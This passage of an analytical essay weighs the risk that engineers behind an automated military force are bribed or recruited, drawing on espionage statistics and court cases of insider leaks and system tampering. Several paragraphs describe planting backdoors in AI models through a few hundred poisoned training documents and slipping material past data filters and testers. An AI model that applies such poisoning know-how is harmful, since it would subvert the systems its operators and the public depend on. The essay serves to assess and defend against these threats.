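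The same counts offer a rough test of whether contractors are more likely to spy than government staff. In 2015 about three million government employees and service members held clearances, so contractors made up roughly 23% of the cleared people ODNI could classify. Of the 45 recent spies who were soldiers, civil servants or contractors, 14 (31%) were contractors. If contractors were no more likely to spy than the others, we would expect about 11. A difference of three people could easily be chance, so these figures give little reason to think that replacing officials with contractors makes spying more likely.

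### The spies nobody caught

Herbig could count only discovered spies whose cases had become public. She writes that there are undoubtedly others. Some have not been discovered, and others are known to the government but not to the public. History News Network quotes the 2002 report in the same series as saying that classified government records "include more cases of espionage" than it could describe.

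The count is least complete for recent years, because a case can take decades to surface. One civilian on Herbig's list began passing information to Israel in 1979 and was not arrested until 2008. Anyone who began in 2005 and went uncaught for as long would be missing from a study that ends in 2015. Seven people on the list began in 2010 or later, and the authorities arrested six of them within eight months. American investigators may have become very quick, but slower cases from those years had also not had time to surface.

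This also weakens a finding Herbig calls heartening, that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% before 1980 to 26% in the 1980s and 18% afterwards. Some of the fall may be real, but the longest-lasting spies from the recent period are also the most likely to have still been at work when the count ended.

Undiscovered spies may also differ from discovered ones, because recruits may be harder to catch than volunteers. Volunteers have to find a buyer, and many telephone or walk into an embassy that the FBI is watching, while recruits already have a buyer, who may be a professional. Going by the dates on Herbig's list, recruits who began spying in 1990 or later were arrested after a median of three years, and volunteers after one. If recruits are harder to catch, more of them will be missing from the count, and foreign services may start a larger share of cases than the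 known quarter.

The FBI often uses undercover agents who pose as foreign buyers. At least ten people in the recent group handed over material in hotel rooms, which Herbig connects with these stings. They were willing to spy, but some might never have met a buyer without the FBI's offer. Counting such cases makes the rate look too high, though probably by much less than leaving out undetected cases makes it look too low.

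All 209 people in the study were American citizens, so the rate may not apply to other countries. An engineer in Taiwan may share a language with Chinese recruiters, and perhaps have relatives or business in China, which would make her easier to approach than most Americans. Israel and the European states have different enemies and hire differently. The study also covers only people who passed on information or meant to, so it would exclude someone who took money to alter a weapon but gave away no secrets.

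### What the rate means for a small workforce

The known rate is therefore too low for the engineers behind an automated force, but nobody knows by how much. If only one spying contractor in ten is ever publicly identified, and foreign services pursue these engineers so hard that ten times as many give in, the rate would be a hundred times higher. We would then expect 1.08 spies in a workforce of 1,000 over 20 years, instead of 0.011. Both tenfold increases are guesses.

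When the expected number of spies is about one, some workforces would have two or three and others none. If λ is the expected number, the chance of at least one spy is 1 − e^(−λ), or 66% here. The table shows the same calculation for other workforces, including the team of 130 and the total of 39,000 imagined earlier for a military with 300 separate AI systems.

| People in the workforce | Chance of at least one spy in 20 years, at the known rate | At ten times the known rate | At a hundred times |
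|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 1.1% | 10% | 66% |
| 39,000 | 34% | 98% | Almost 100% |

The choice of multiplier matters far more than the other assumptions. At the known rate, doubling or halving the number of contractors changes the result for 1,000 people by about one percentage point, whereas multiplying that rate by a hundred makes a very unlikely event likely. A ruler who relied only on the public record could conclude that his engineers were almost certainly loyal, but if he expected skilled enemies to concentrate on them, he would have to plan for a spy among them.

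The workforce of 39,000 is likely to contain a spy even if the true rate is only a few times the known rate, but that spy could affect only one system in 300. A team of 130 is much less likely to contain one, but the 13% chance in the last column would still be high if every system depended on that team's model.

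## How have individual engineers been recruited?

The biggest guess in that calculation is how much harder a foreign service would try to recruit these engineers than ordinary contractors. A handful of cases cannot settle this, but they show how engineers and buyers have found each other, how much money changed hands and who exposed the engineer. All but one come from American prosecutions.

### An executive who found his own buyer

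Peter Williams worked for Trenchant, a subsidiary of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Its researchers look for zero-days, which are flaws in phones and software that the makers have not yet discovered, and write tools to exploit them. Trenchant sells the tools to intelligence agencies in the United States and four allied countries. Williams, an Australian who had once worked for his country's signals intelligence agency, became general manager in October 2024. According to *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*, an article on the computer-security news site Zero Day, he had "super user" access to the firm's secure network. He could see both the tools and the logs that might have shown someone stealing them.

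Williams made the first approach himself rather than being sought out by a foreign officer. In April 2022 he opened an anonymous email account in the name of John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Prosecutors say he picked the broker because it paid the highest prices on the open market. His first contract was for $240,000. In September 2023 the broker announced online that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits, and that December Williams signed a contract for $2 million. The price was "consistent with a public bug bounty", an advertised reward for software flaws, according to court papers quoted in Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025).

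Each contract promised Williams money once the broker confirmed that the tool worked, and more if it kept working. Such a tool can become useless when the software's maker repairs the flaw, so Williams also sold support, in one case for at least three months at $10,000 a month. The broker was therefore paying for Williams's continued access as well as for the code. An enemy who had bought a weakness in a fleet of drones would have the same reason to keep paying, because the next update might remove it.

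Prosecutors say Williams earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025, and the broker's money added roughly half that amount on top. In a letter to the court, he described depression, burnout and financial difficulties. Prosecutors blamed a growing taste for luxury, and he did spend more than $700,000 on holidays. These accounts could both be true, and in either case his large salary did not stop him from taking the broker's money.

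In October 2024 Trenchant learned that some of its code had reached a foreign broker and opened an inquiry. Williams oversaw the company investigator. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that he was in charge of the inquiry and fired a researcher. The researcher said he worked on iPhone tools and had no access to the Chrome browser tools he was suspected of leaking. Zero Day raises the possibility that Williams steered suspicion towards the researcher, though prosecutors claim only that Williams stood by while a subordinate was blamed.

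He kept selling code, and in June 2025 he signed a contract for $500,000. He delivered the code days before he met FBI agents to discuss the thefts. When they asked how someone might get code out of the building, he suggested copying it to a phone or portable drive, which was how he had done it. He confessed in August, after agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts.

A judge sentenced him in February 2026 to 87 months in prison for stealing eight components over three years. The Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* also lists a forfeiture of $1.3 million and a loss to the company of $35 million. A prosecutor put the sales at "up to $4 million", the amount the contracts promised, but the manager received about $1.3 million, according to a second department release.

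The $35 million figure is uncertain because, Zero Day reports, it began as Williams's own estimate to the FBI of what two of the eight tools were worth. Prosecutors then asked for that amount in restitution. The hearing planned for May 2026 never took place, and the court instead ordered him to pay the companies $10 million on top of the $1.3 million in restitution he already owed.

Operation Zero may never have known that "John Taylor" was Williams. A disloyal engineer can find a broker that publishes its prices, so the broker does not have to look for him. Selling to a broker is also easier for the engineer to justify to himself. Williams's lawyer argued that the tools were commercial products, that the broker also had business customers, and that nobody had shown his client knew the Russian government would get them. But this kind of market depends on buyers being able to test the goods.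 A hidden change to a fleet's software would be harder to sell to a stranger, who could not easily check that the change had reached the machines.

### How a foreign service looks for an engineer

An intelligence officer who seeks out recruits rather than waiting for volunteers usually works in stages. He first identifies people who have access to what he wants, then assesses what they know, what they need and whether they might report him. Next he develops the relationship with favours and harmless requests. He then makes the pitch, asking the person to do something that both of them understand to be wrong. If the person agrees, he becomes their handler, setting tasks, arranging payment and keeping their contact secret.

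Yanjun Xu, a deputy division director in China's Ministry of State Security, targeted employees of aviation companies from at least 2013. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, he gave a Chinese student in Chicago, Ji Chaoqun, the names of at least nine people in America, and Ji sent back reports on their backgrounds. Xu used universities, front companies and false names. Employees often received an invitation to lecture in China, with paid travel and a stipend.

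An honest engineer could accept such an invitation, since universities often pay visiting speakers. The visit was useful to Xu even if the guest never agreed to anything, because his colleagues could take the visitor to dinner while others copied the data on the computer left in the hotel room.

In March 2017 an employee of GE Aviation in Cincinnati received one of these invitations. GE made a composite engine fan module that no other company had managed to copy. The employee went to China two months later, gave the talk and met Xu. After the trip the FBI took over the employee's side of the correspondence. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information and received a two-page document marked proprietary. He then asked for a list of the files on the employee's work computer and suggested meeting in Europe.

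On 1 April 2018 Xu travelled to Belgium with cash and photographs of the GE employee, and police arrested him there. He later received a 20-year sentence. The employee faced no charges, according to Flying's *Chinese Intel Officer Sentenced to 20 Years for Aviation Espionage*. President Biden's *Executive Grant of Clemency* (2024) ended Xu's imprisonment early on grounds of national interest. The clemency was part of an exchange for three Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

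Xu spent thirteen months on the GE employee and got two pages that the company had chosen to give him. This does not show whether the employee would have given in, because the FBI was answering Xu's requests by the time they became serious. Xu did better at a French engine manufacturer's plant in China, where he had recruited insiders. In 2013 he had one of them plant malware on the work computer of a French colleague who often visited the plant, hoping to get into the company's network in France. A recruiter who cannot win over an engineer may therefore recruit someone with physical access to the engineer's computer instead.

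Technical careers make potential recruits easier to spot. Xu probably had to know who worked on what before he could invite people to lecture, and specialists tend to make this public. They publish papers, speak at conferences and list their employers and projects online, partly because their next job may depend on it. Employers sometimes disclose it too. The US Navy's aviation command publicly named the man who had ensured the encryption and packaging of an F-35 mission data file, which a foreign intelligence officer might otherwise have struggled to find out. Someone who holds a signing key has less reason to publish, and a sensible employer would keep her name out of its announcements.

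### The neighbour

Spotting can also happen by accident. Time's *Neighbors, yes. And spies?* describes William Bell, a 61-year-old radar engineer who had spent 29 years at Hughes Aircraft, a large American defence contractor. In 1977 he met Marian Zacharski, a salesman for the Polish American Machinery Corporation who lived in the same apartment complex near Los Angeles, and they became friends.

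Bell testified that he had been "financially strapped" and had taken documents from Hughes in return for gold and cash. Newsweek's *Poland's Man in Playa Del Ray* (1981) describes a messy divorce, a second marriage to a much younger woman, an expensive new car and a need for $12,000. The subjects of the documents included an advanced radar and an anti-tank weapon, and Polish agents received film of the documents at secret meetings in Europe. A press report of the trial, available in the CIA's public archive, puts his earnings at about $95,000, while the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Swaps 4 Spies for 25 Jailed in East Bloc* (1985) puts them at $110,000.

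Investigators for the US Senate concluded that Zacharski had come to America as a trained spy posing as a salesman. An account on CrimeReads, a website about crime writing, says they were wrong and calls him an accidental agent. An extract from John Pomfret's history of Polish and American intelligence, published by Texas Public Radio (2021), also introduces him as a salesman. If this is right, Bell was recruited because Zacharski, who had a use for radar secrets, happened to live nearby and had time to notice that he needed cash, not because anyone had picked him from a list of radar engineers.

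Hughes did not catch Bell. CrimeReads reports that the information about him came from a Polish defector through the CIA, and that 250 days of surveillance produced hardly any proof of espionage. FBI agents questioned Bell in June 1981, and he confessed that afternoon. He then helped to convict Zacharski, who had befriended him, by wearing a recorder to Zacharski's door. Bell received eight years in prison and a $10,000 fine, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Polish spy gets 'life' for spilling US secrets*. Zacharski received a life sentence but went home in a prisoner exchange in 1985.

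### Why buyers are wary of volunteers

When an engineer volunteers, the foreign service doesn't have to find him, but it does have to decide whether he is genuine. The CIA took two years to decide this about Adolf Tolkachev, a leading systems designer at a radar research institute in Moscow, who became one of its most valuable agents in the Soviet Union. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), an unclassified history by a retired CIA officer, describes the case.

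In January 1977 Tolkachev walked up to an American at a Moscow petrol station, who happened to be the CIA's local chief, and left a note on his car seat. The KGB, the Soviet security service, regularly sent out false volunteers, known as dangles, to expose CIA officers, so CIA headquarters refused to reply. The agency was afraid to meet him without knowing his name, which he was afraid to put in a note. He made seven approaches in about fourteen months before a CIA officer spoke to him on the telephone, and they first met on New Year's Day 1979.

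Tolkachev called himself "a dissident at heart". The Soviet authorities had executed his wife's mother in 1938 and sent her father to a labour camp, and Tolkachev told at least one CIA officer that this was a key reason for his spying. He had begun to write leaflets but decided they would achieve nothing, whereas his work gave him information the Americans could use.

He still bargained hard over money, and once explained that by "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. Later he admitted that his demands were unrealistic and said he wanted the money as proof that the CIA valued him. In 1980 they agreed on a yearly salary equal to the American president's for 1979, with higher pay in later years. Most of it would stay in an account until he left the country. He already earned nearly three times the average Soviet wage.

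Tolkachev gave the CIA hundreds of rolls of film. American military officials said that his early material alone had saved them up to five years of research and development. He first photographed documents with a miniature camera in the open office he shared with 24 other people, but almost all of that film was unreadable. In June 1979 the CIA gave him an ordinary 35-mm camera, and he began photographing documents at home during his lunch break. In December 1979 his institute began to make staff leave their building passes at the library when they borrowed secret papers, so he could no longer take the papers home and had to photograph them in the men's toilet. The institute dropped the rule within three months because the women who made up most of its staff could no longer go shopping at lunchtime.

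Soviet authorities arrested him in June 1985 and executed him the following year. According to news reports, a former CIA officer, Edward Lee Howard, had betrayed him. As with Bell, the information that exposed him came from the buyer's side, and his colleagues seem to have noticed nothing.

The FBI exploits the same uncertainty by posing as the buyer. Brian Orr was a civilian employee of the Air Force Research Laboratory in New York State from 2009 to 2011. Part of his job was to find weaknesses in the network that controls American military satellites. He lost his top secret clearance because of poor work and odd behaviour, according to Military Times' *Man who tried to sell secrets to China sentenced* (2014). He then resigned but kept training materials for the network.

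In the autumn of 2013 Orr handed those materials to an undercover FBI agent posing as a Chinese intelligence officer, and received $5,000. The meetings took place over about two months. He described himself as the "foremost expert on attacking the computer network" and offered, for a "big reward", to explain how to destroy the satellite system. He may have been boasting, since he also said he would need to leave the country before he could do anything to the network. The Justice Department's *Former Air Force Employee Sentenced To Prison For Retaining Stolen Government Property* gives his sentence as 37 months but does not specify who made the first approach.

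John Rowe spent nearly 40 years as a test engineer for several defence contractors, and his work included electronic warfare systems for the Air Force. After security violations and worrying remarks about Russia, he was judged a possible insider threat and lost his job. In March 2020 he told an undercover agent, who he thought was Russian, that he was not loyal to the United States. He gave the agent secret details of how American fighters jam or deceive enemy systems, and exchanged more than 300 emails with his supposed handler over the next eight months.

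The Justice Department's *Former Defense Contractor Sentenced to Over 10 Years in Prison* mentions no payment. An official said Rowe had acted "out of spite", and Rowe wrote in one email that he would "go work for the other team" if he could not find a job in America. FBI agents arrested him in December 2021. He then repeated some of the same secrets to relatives on recorded prison calls, and in 2025 he was sentenced to 126 months in prison.

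Each employer had noticed something was wrong and removed the man's access before he met the FBI's agent. Both men still had information to offer, and Rowe's dismissal also gave him a grievance. It is uncertain whether either would have found a real buyer. Judging by the trouble Tolkachev had, a careful foreign service would probably have hesitated over a dismissed engineer so eager to talk.

### Money, ideology, compromise and ego

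Intelligence officers often sum up the motives for spying as money, ideology, compromise and ego (MICE). Compromise means blackmail or another threat. Ego covers vanity and the wish for recognition, and people often use it to include revenge.

Bell and Williams fit fairly well under money, and Tolkachev under ideology. None of the engineers here spied because of blackmail, which is consistent with Herbig's finding that coercion was not the main motive of any recent American spy. Ego is a less satisfactory category because it covers Rowe's spite, Orr's boasting and Tolkachev's wish for a salary that showed his importance, and a recruiter would have to treat the three men quite differently.

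More seriously, the scheme describes people after they have spied but does little to identify them beforehand, because plenty of honest engineers also have debts, political opinions and a high regard for their own work. Most spies also have several motives, and they explain themselves when they have something to gain by it. Williams wrote about his depression to the judge about to sentence him, and Tolkachev described his convictions to officers while negotiating his pay with them.

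MICE also leaves out the relationship between the spy and the recruiter. Bell needed money, but so do many people who never sell a document, and he might never have sold one if his neighbour had been only a machinery salesman. The stages of recruitment cover this better because they allow for a person's willingness to grow over time. An employer who looks only for debt or extreme opinions could miss an engineer who has neither but has begun to accept favours from a new acquaintance.

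### What a sailor's access was worth

Jinchao Wei, a sailor, went through almost the whole recruitment process in a few weeks. He was a machinist's mate on the USS *Essex*, an amphibious assault ship based in San Diego, and his clearance gave him access to information about its weapons and propulsion. On 14 February 2022 a Chinese intelligence officer contacted him on social media, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state shipbuilder. The officer offered $500 and asked Wei to walk the pier each day to see which ships were in port.

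Eight days after he was first approached, Wei told a friend that this was obviously espionage, and the friend advised him to delete the contact. The next day Wei moved the conversation to a more secure app and began to spy, even though the Navy had recently trained him to recognise such approaches. The officer, whom he called "Big Brother Andy", gave him a new phone and computer, asked for receipts and offered him and his mother a trip to China. Wei supplied about 60 technical manuals, along with photographs and reports on ships, until his arrest in August 2023. The Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China* says he received more than $12,000 over 18 months.

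Wei received about $670 a month. Williams received $1.3 million over roughly 40 months, or about $32,500 a month, nearly fifty times as much. If all of Wei's money was for manuals, he earned $200 per manual, while Williams averaged more than $160,000 per tool. Wei still received the longer sentence, 200 months against 87, because a jury convicted him of espionage and Williams pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets.

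The two men sold to different buyers, and only Williams could compare his offer with an advertised price, so the difference in what they were paid can't be explained simply by one being a soldier and the other an engineer. Bell was also an engineer, but he earned about $100,000 in the years after he met Zacharski, and Orr took $5,000. Wei also had more access than his rank suggests, because the manuals described systems on other ships like the *Essex*. The manuals could help an enemy plan an attack on any of those ships, though Wei could not have changed how the ships worked.

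The prices probably depended as much on what each man knew about the market as on what his secrets were worth. Tolkachev had heard on American radio that the defection of a Soviet pilot would cost his country $3 billion in new equipment for one type of fighter, and he reasoned that "several million dollars is not too fantastic a price" for details of the replacement. The CIA paid him much less, and he kept working for it. An engineer with access to an automated force might likewise settle for a small fraction of what her help was worth to an enemy, particularly if she had only one buyer and no idea what another would pay.

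## Have insiders been bribed to alter systems, not only to leak secrets?

The spies in those cases all supplied information, and nobody paid any of them to change how a weapon worked. The closest any of them came to altering a system was when one of Xu's recruits planted malware on a French colleague's computer, and that malware was also meant to steal data. An enemy who wanted to turn an automated force against its ruler would need someone to alter the machines' software or give him access to alter it himself.

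Espionage statistics cannot show how often people do this, because Herbig's count leaves out anyone who altered a weapon without giving away secrets.

An engineer willing to sell a document might still refuse to alter a weapon. A leak leaves the original in place, and Tolkachev's institute seems never to have noticed that he was photographing its papers. An alteration stays in the system, where a colleague may find it and records may show who made it. If it works, it causes a failure, and investigators will look for whoever handled the software. The failure may also kill people on the engineer's own side, which is harder to excuse than selling a manual. Even Orr said he would have to leave the country before he could act against the satellite network.

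Some engineers might find altering a system safer than leaking secrets. Leaking often means dealing with a handler for years, and information from the buyer's side exposed both Bell and Tolkachev. An alteration may take only an afternoon, and it may be small. In an experiment that IAPS cites, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. A bribed trainer might therefore need to hide only a few hundred files.

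Commercial bribery offers better evidence than espionage, because criminals often want an employee to do something to a computer system rather than describe it.

### From misusing a login to installing malware

The American phone company AT&T used to sell phones below cost or on instalments, and locked each one to its network until the customer had paid. Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, made money by unlocking them early. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, in the summer of 2012 he used the name Frank Zhang to contact an employee at an AT&T call centre near Seattle through Facebook. Fahd offered the employee large sums to unlock phones secretly and asked the employee to recruit others.

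At first, Fahd sent the bribed workers batches of phone identification numbers, and they used their own logins to unlock phones that did not qualify. They misused their access but did not alter the system.

In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder, so Fahd hired a software developer to write malware that would unlock phones without the workers' help. He paid insiders to tell him how AT&T's computers worked and to alter the company's systems by installing programs that collected more information, including other employees' logins. The developer used this information to improve the malware, and Fahd could eventually unlock phones from Pakistan.

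It is less clear how many individuals moved from misusing a login to installing malware. The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network* reports that the call-centre workers Fahd had bribed left or lost their jobs around the time of the change. The U.S. Department of Justice's earlier announcement, *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019), describes an indictment alleging that AT&T dismissed only some of them and that the rest helped with the malware. If the indictment is right, at least a few people who had agreed to misuse their logins later agreed to tamper with the system.

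Fahd also paid some of his early recruits to identify colleagues who might take a bribe. Call-centre workers might already know which of their colleagues were short of money, which a recruiter abroad would struggle to learn. This matters for an automated force because some alterations need two people. A bribed trainer who has worked with the testers for years may be the best person to judge which of them would leave something out of a report.

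Prosecutors alleged one insider received $428,500 over five years, and three others admitted taking thousands of dollars. Fahd had the workers set up fake businesses and write invoices to explain the deposits. AT&T counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones and put its loss at about $201.5 million, or $106 a phone. A judge sentenced Fahd to 12 years in prison. Courts ordered the bribed employees to repay about $877,000 of the loss between them. If Fahd paid them roughly that much, which is only a guess, AT&T lost about $230 for every dollar of bribes.

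### What $2,700 bought in Brazil

C&M Software is one of eight companies approved by Brazil's central bank to connect financial institutions to its systems, including Pix, the country's instant payment system. In March 2025 a stranger approached a C&M worker in a São Paulo bar and paid him 5,000 reais for his login. In May the worker received instructions to enter commands in the company's systems for another 10,000 reais. The commands gave a criminal group access from outside. This chronology comes from *Ataque bilionário ao sistema financeiro* (2025), a report by the Brazilian security company Apura, published by LACNIC, the Latin American internet registry. The two payments totaled about $2,700, according to Greig's *Brazilian police arrest IT worker over $100 million cyber theft*.

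The worker held a low-level position. Apura's report describes him as a junior developer, while Correio Braziliense's *O maior ataque hacker da história do país* (2025) calls him an outsourced IT operator. He told police that he had sold his credentials, according to an Associated Press report in The Gleaner, *Police in Brazil arrest suspect over $100M banking hack* (2025).

The group waited until the early hours of Monday 30 June, when few people were likely to be watching. Between 2.03 and 7.04 it transferred 541 million reais (about $100 million) from the central-bank account of one institution, BMP Money Plus, in 166 transactions to 29 companies and 79 individuals. Two other institutions told police they had lost 104 million and 49 million reais. Early estimates of the total stolen ranged from 400 million to 4 billion reais, and the press reported a preliminary central-bank figure of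 800 million.

The payment system accepted the transfers because they carried valid signatures. Apura considers it likely, but not proven, that the thieves accessed private keys that C&M's clients had left with the company so that it could sign payments for them. The central bank's system relied on the paying institution to have confirmed that it meant to pay, and did not check this itself. A drone that installs any properly signed update relies on its manufacturer in much the same way.

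The worker does not seem to have been a signer or to have had any authority over the keys, but he let in people who then found a way to use the keys. This makes it harder to count the people worth bribing. About a hundred people may be able to write the mission data for a fleet of aircraft, but others run their computers, and one of those administrators might be able to let attackers in the same way. The administrators would probably include contractors and junior staff.

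C&M said that nobody had found a technical flaw in its systems and that the incident began with the misuse of an employee's credentials. If so, an inspection of its software the day before the worker entered the commands might have found nothing wrong. The bribe was also more valuable because C&M connected banks to the central bank. When the central bank cut the company off, nearly 300 institutions that relied on it had their payments disrupted. In the terms used earlier, *s* was large because so many organisations had bought the same service.

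The case still falls short of what an enemy of an automated force would want. The worker changed who could get into the system, but the payment software still worked as designed, so anyone who looked at an account could see the money leaving. A hidden change to how drones recognise vehicles would have to survive testing and then cause no odd behaviour, possibly for years, until it was used.

### Two offers that came to little

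Criminals made a much larger offer to a Tesla employee, but the plot failed. Egor Kriuchkov, a Russian who had met the man years before, sent him a WhatsApp message on 16 July 2020. *The FBI broke up a Russian hacker plot to extort millions* (Pressman, 2020) describes what followed. Two weeks later, Kriuchkov flew to California and drove to Nevada, where the employee worked at Tesla's battery factory. They spent a few days together. On 3 August, after dinner and many drinks in Reno, Kriuchkov proposed a "special project" in which the employee would install malware to steal data while Kriuchkov's partners distracted the company's defenders with a noisy attack from outside. The group would then threaten to publish the data unless Tesla paid.

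The pitch came 18 days after the first message, and the approach followed the usual stages of recruitment quite closely. It failed because the employee reported it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian National Pleads Guilty to Conspiracy to Introduce Malware*, he told the company, which promptly called the FBI. Agents listened in as Kriuchkov continued to negotiate, and arrested him before he could leave the country.

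Press accounts often give the bribe as $1 million, but in Pressman's chronology Kriuchkov offered that sum on 18 August, when the FBI was already involved. The judge put the offer at $500,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian to be Deported After Failed Tesla Ransomware Plot*. The employee's honesty is not in doubt, but he seems to have decided to refuse before anyone offered him $1 million.

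The group hoped to extort $4 million from Tesla and was prepared to give the insider between an eighth and a quarter of that. Kriuchkov spent about ten months in custody and had to pay Tesla $14,825 for the cost of investigating the plot. The court papers mention at least one other company the conspirators had tried and failed to attack, which suggests Tesla's employee was not the only person they approached.

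A later group of criminals did find a willing insider, at the computer-security company CrowdStrike, but may have gained little from him. In November 2025 the group, which calls itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, published pictures of the company's internal screens. A CrowdStrike spokesperson said that the company had dismissed an employee the month before for sharing pictures of his screen, and that its "systems were never compromised" (Paganini, 2025, *CrowdStrike denies breach after insider sent internal screenshots to hackers*).

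The hackers said instead that they had agreed to pay the insider $25,000 for access to CrowdStrike's network and had received digital tokens that would let them log in as him, but that the company had already detected him and cut him off. In both accounts, the hackers gained no lasting access, but neither side is neutral. According to SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Insider Helped Hackers Falsely Claim System Breach*, the hackers at first presented the screenshots as proof that they had broken in another way. A buyer who gets only screenshots can still use them to embarrass the company and impress the next insider.

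The same hackers soon advertised for more insiders. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that they listed the industries they wanted to recruit from, including insurance, telecommunications and carmaking, and tried to reassure anyone worried by what had happened at CrowdStrike. Krebs on Security (2025) adds that they offered insiders a share of any ransom. Advertising saves criminals from having to search for a disloyal employee, much as the Russian broker's price list did with Williams. But it also attracts journalists and undercover police, and a foreign intelligence service planning a hidden change to a weapon would have more reason than an extortionist to avoid that attention.

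### Payment and damage

These four cases show how loosely the size of a bribe is connected with the harm it does.

| Case | Payment to the insider | Leak or alteration | Damage | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T, from 2012 | Allegedly $428,500 to one employee; thousands to others | Misuse of logins, then alteration | About $201.5 million | Not clear from the public accounts; new procedures disrupted the first scheme |
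| Tesla, 2020 | $500,000 or $1 million offered, none known to have been paid | Alteration, to obtain a leak | None, apart from the cost of investigating | The employee told the company |
| C&M Software, 2025 | About $2,700 | Sale of access, with a small alteration | About $100 million at one institution | An employee of another bank telephoned the victim |
| CrowdStrike, 2025 | Hackers say they agreed to pay $25,000 | Leak, and perhaps sale of access | No breach, according to the company | An internal investigation |

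The smallest payment led to one of the largest losses. BMP lost about 36,000 reais for every real paid to the C&M worker, or about 25,000 after subtracting the 160 million reais it says it recovered. The largest offer, made at Tesla, failed.

A bribe has to satisfy the insider, who may not know what the buyer can do with his help. A junior developer may think of his login as a password, but the people in the bar knew it could lead them to the reserves of several banks. The developer also had no way to seek a competing offer. A share of the ransom would tie an insider's pay more closely to the damage, but a state that wants to disable an enemy's drones collects no ransom.

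Newspapers exaggerate the contrast between small bribes and huge thefts, because they usually don't report a small bribe that leads to nothing, and many companies would keep it to themselves. Four cases can't show what a typical insider would accept, but they do show that an enemy need not always pay in proportion to what he hopes to gain. A ruler therefore can't assume that an engineer would be too expensive to bribe.

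A high salary is also uncertain protection. It might have made the C&M worker less interested in 5,000 reais, but Williams earned far more and still sold his employer's tools. The Tesla employee may have acted out of loyalty, fear of prison or dislike of the plan, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that his pay was the reason.

For a state, the price of a bribe probably matters less than the chance that the engineer will report it. Kriuchkov's partners lost him and their plan because one person told his employer about the offer. A foreign intelligence service that was reported might also reveal which system it was interested in and put the owner on guard for years.

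### Who noticed

Two of these schemes came to light because someone reported them, and only one of those people worked for the company under attack. At four in the morning on 30 June, an employee of a Brazilian bank called CorpX telephoned an executive at BMP to say that 18 million reais had just arrived from BMP's account. The executive then found the other unauthorised transfers and alerted C&M an hour later. BMP stopped the thefts at about seven. Two cryptocurrency trading platforms had noticed unusual purchases shortly after midnight, and one provider blocked transactions and warned BMP.

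According to LACNIC, the first known warnings came from the institutions receiving the stolen money. C&M seems to have learned of the thefts from its customer. A receiving bank could see a large payment arrive even if the thieves had hidden how they got in.

An automated force might have fewer such outsiders. If someone altered drones to miss a certain kind of truck, the people best placed to notice would be the smugglers or soldiers in the truck, who would have no reason to report it. Honest soldiers working beside the drones might see the truck drive past, and an ally flying the same type might notice that its own drones behaved differently. Both kinds of detection depend on the ruler having left some people, or some other machines, able to compare what happened with what should have happened.

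Alterations that take effect immediately are also easier to catch than ones that wait. The thieves began moving BMP's money as soon as they used their access, which exposed them within hours. The commands the worker had entered in May had gone unnoticed for weeks. A backdoor in a drone could likewise stay hidden until a war began, and the first person to discover it might be a commander whose drones had stopped responding.

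### From company systems to weapons

The AT&T case shows that some insiders will alter systems for money, not only sell secrets. Insiders there were paid to install malware over several years, and they continued after the company had begun to dismiss people. Nothing published suggests that Fahd had to threaten them.

The telephone company workers may have found it easy to believe that they were harming nobody in particular, since the company lost payments on phones and customers who wanted to leave could do so. The C&M worker could perhaps have thought something similar about banks. An engineer who plants a fault in a weapon has to accept that soldiers may die because of it, possibly including people she has met. But if she hates her government, she may see the fault as a way to save lives, and would be more willing to plant it than to steal from a telephone company. Tolkachev's history suggests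 that such people are a greater threat to a dictator than to a telephone company.

The work is also harder. Fahd's malware had to function on AT&T's computers, and he could see whether a phone was unlocked. The people who bought access to C&M could see how much money they had taken. A foreign service that paid for a backdoor in a recognition model would have no such proof, and the next round of training might remove the backdoor. The service might ask for a demonstration, but testing the backdoor on a deployed drone could expose it. This uncertainty gives the force some protection, because a cautious service may decide to spend its money on stolen designs instead.

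An enemy can reduce that difficulty by asking the insider for less. The AT&T and C&M insiders both helped an outsider get in, and the outsider did the skilled work. An IAPS story set in 2028 describes a similar division of labour. Chinese operatives trick engineers at an AI company into revealing their logins, study how the company filters its training data, and then plant material that the filters will miss. The story involves no bribery, but a bribed insider could supply the same logins and knowledge without altering anything herself, and might think of it as a leak.

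This makes the distinction between leaks and alterations a weaker guide to how people will behave. Someone who would never touch the software may still sell a password or explain how a filter works, and the buyer can use either to alter the system. Espionage cases are therefore more relevant than they first appear, but how much more depends on whether the stolen information would get the buyer past the remaining checks.

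### A case involving a military or police AI system

No bribed insider is publicly known to have altered a military or police AI system in service. Writing about the possibility draws mostly on experiments, imagined scenarios and attacks on other kinds of system. IAPS describes a real attack on an AI model, DeepSeek R1, but an outsider carried it out without bribing anyone.

There would probably be no publicly known cases even if engineers were fairly easy to corrupt. Suppose that 39,000 people, the number imagined earlier for a force with 300 AI systems, had already worked on military AI for five years, or 195,000 person-years in total. At the known rate for American contractors, we would expect about 0.1 publicly known spies of any kind. If foreign services had succeeded with these people ten times as often, and the same share of cases had become public, we would expect about one. The chance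 of seeing none would still be 35%, and any spy who became known would more likely have leaked something than altered it.

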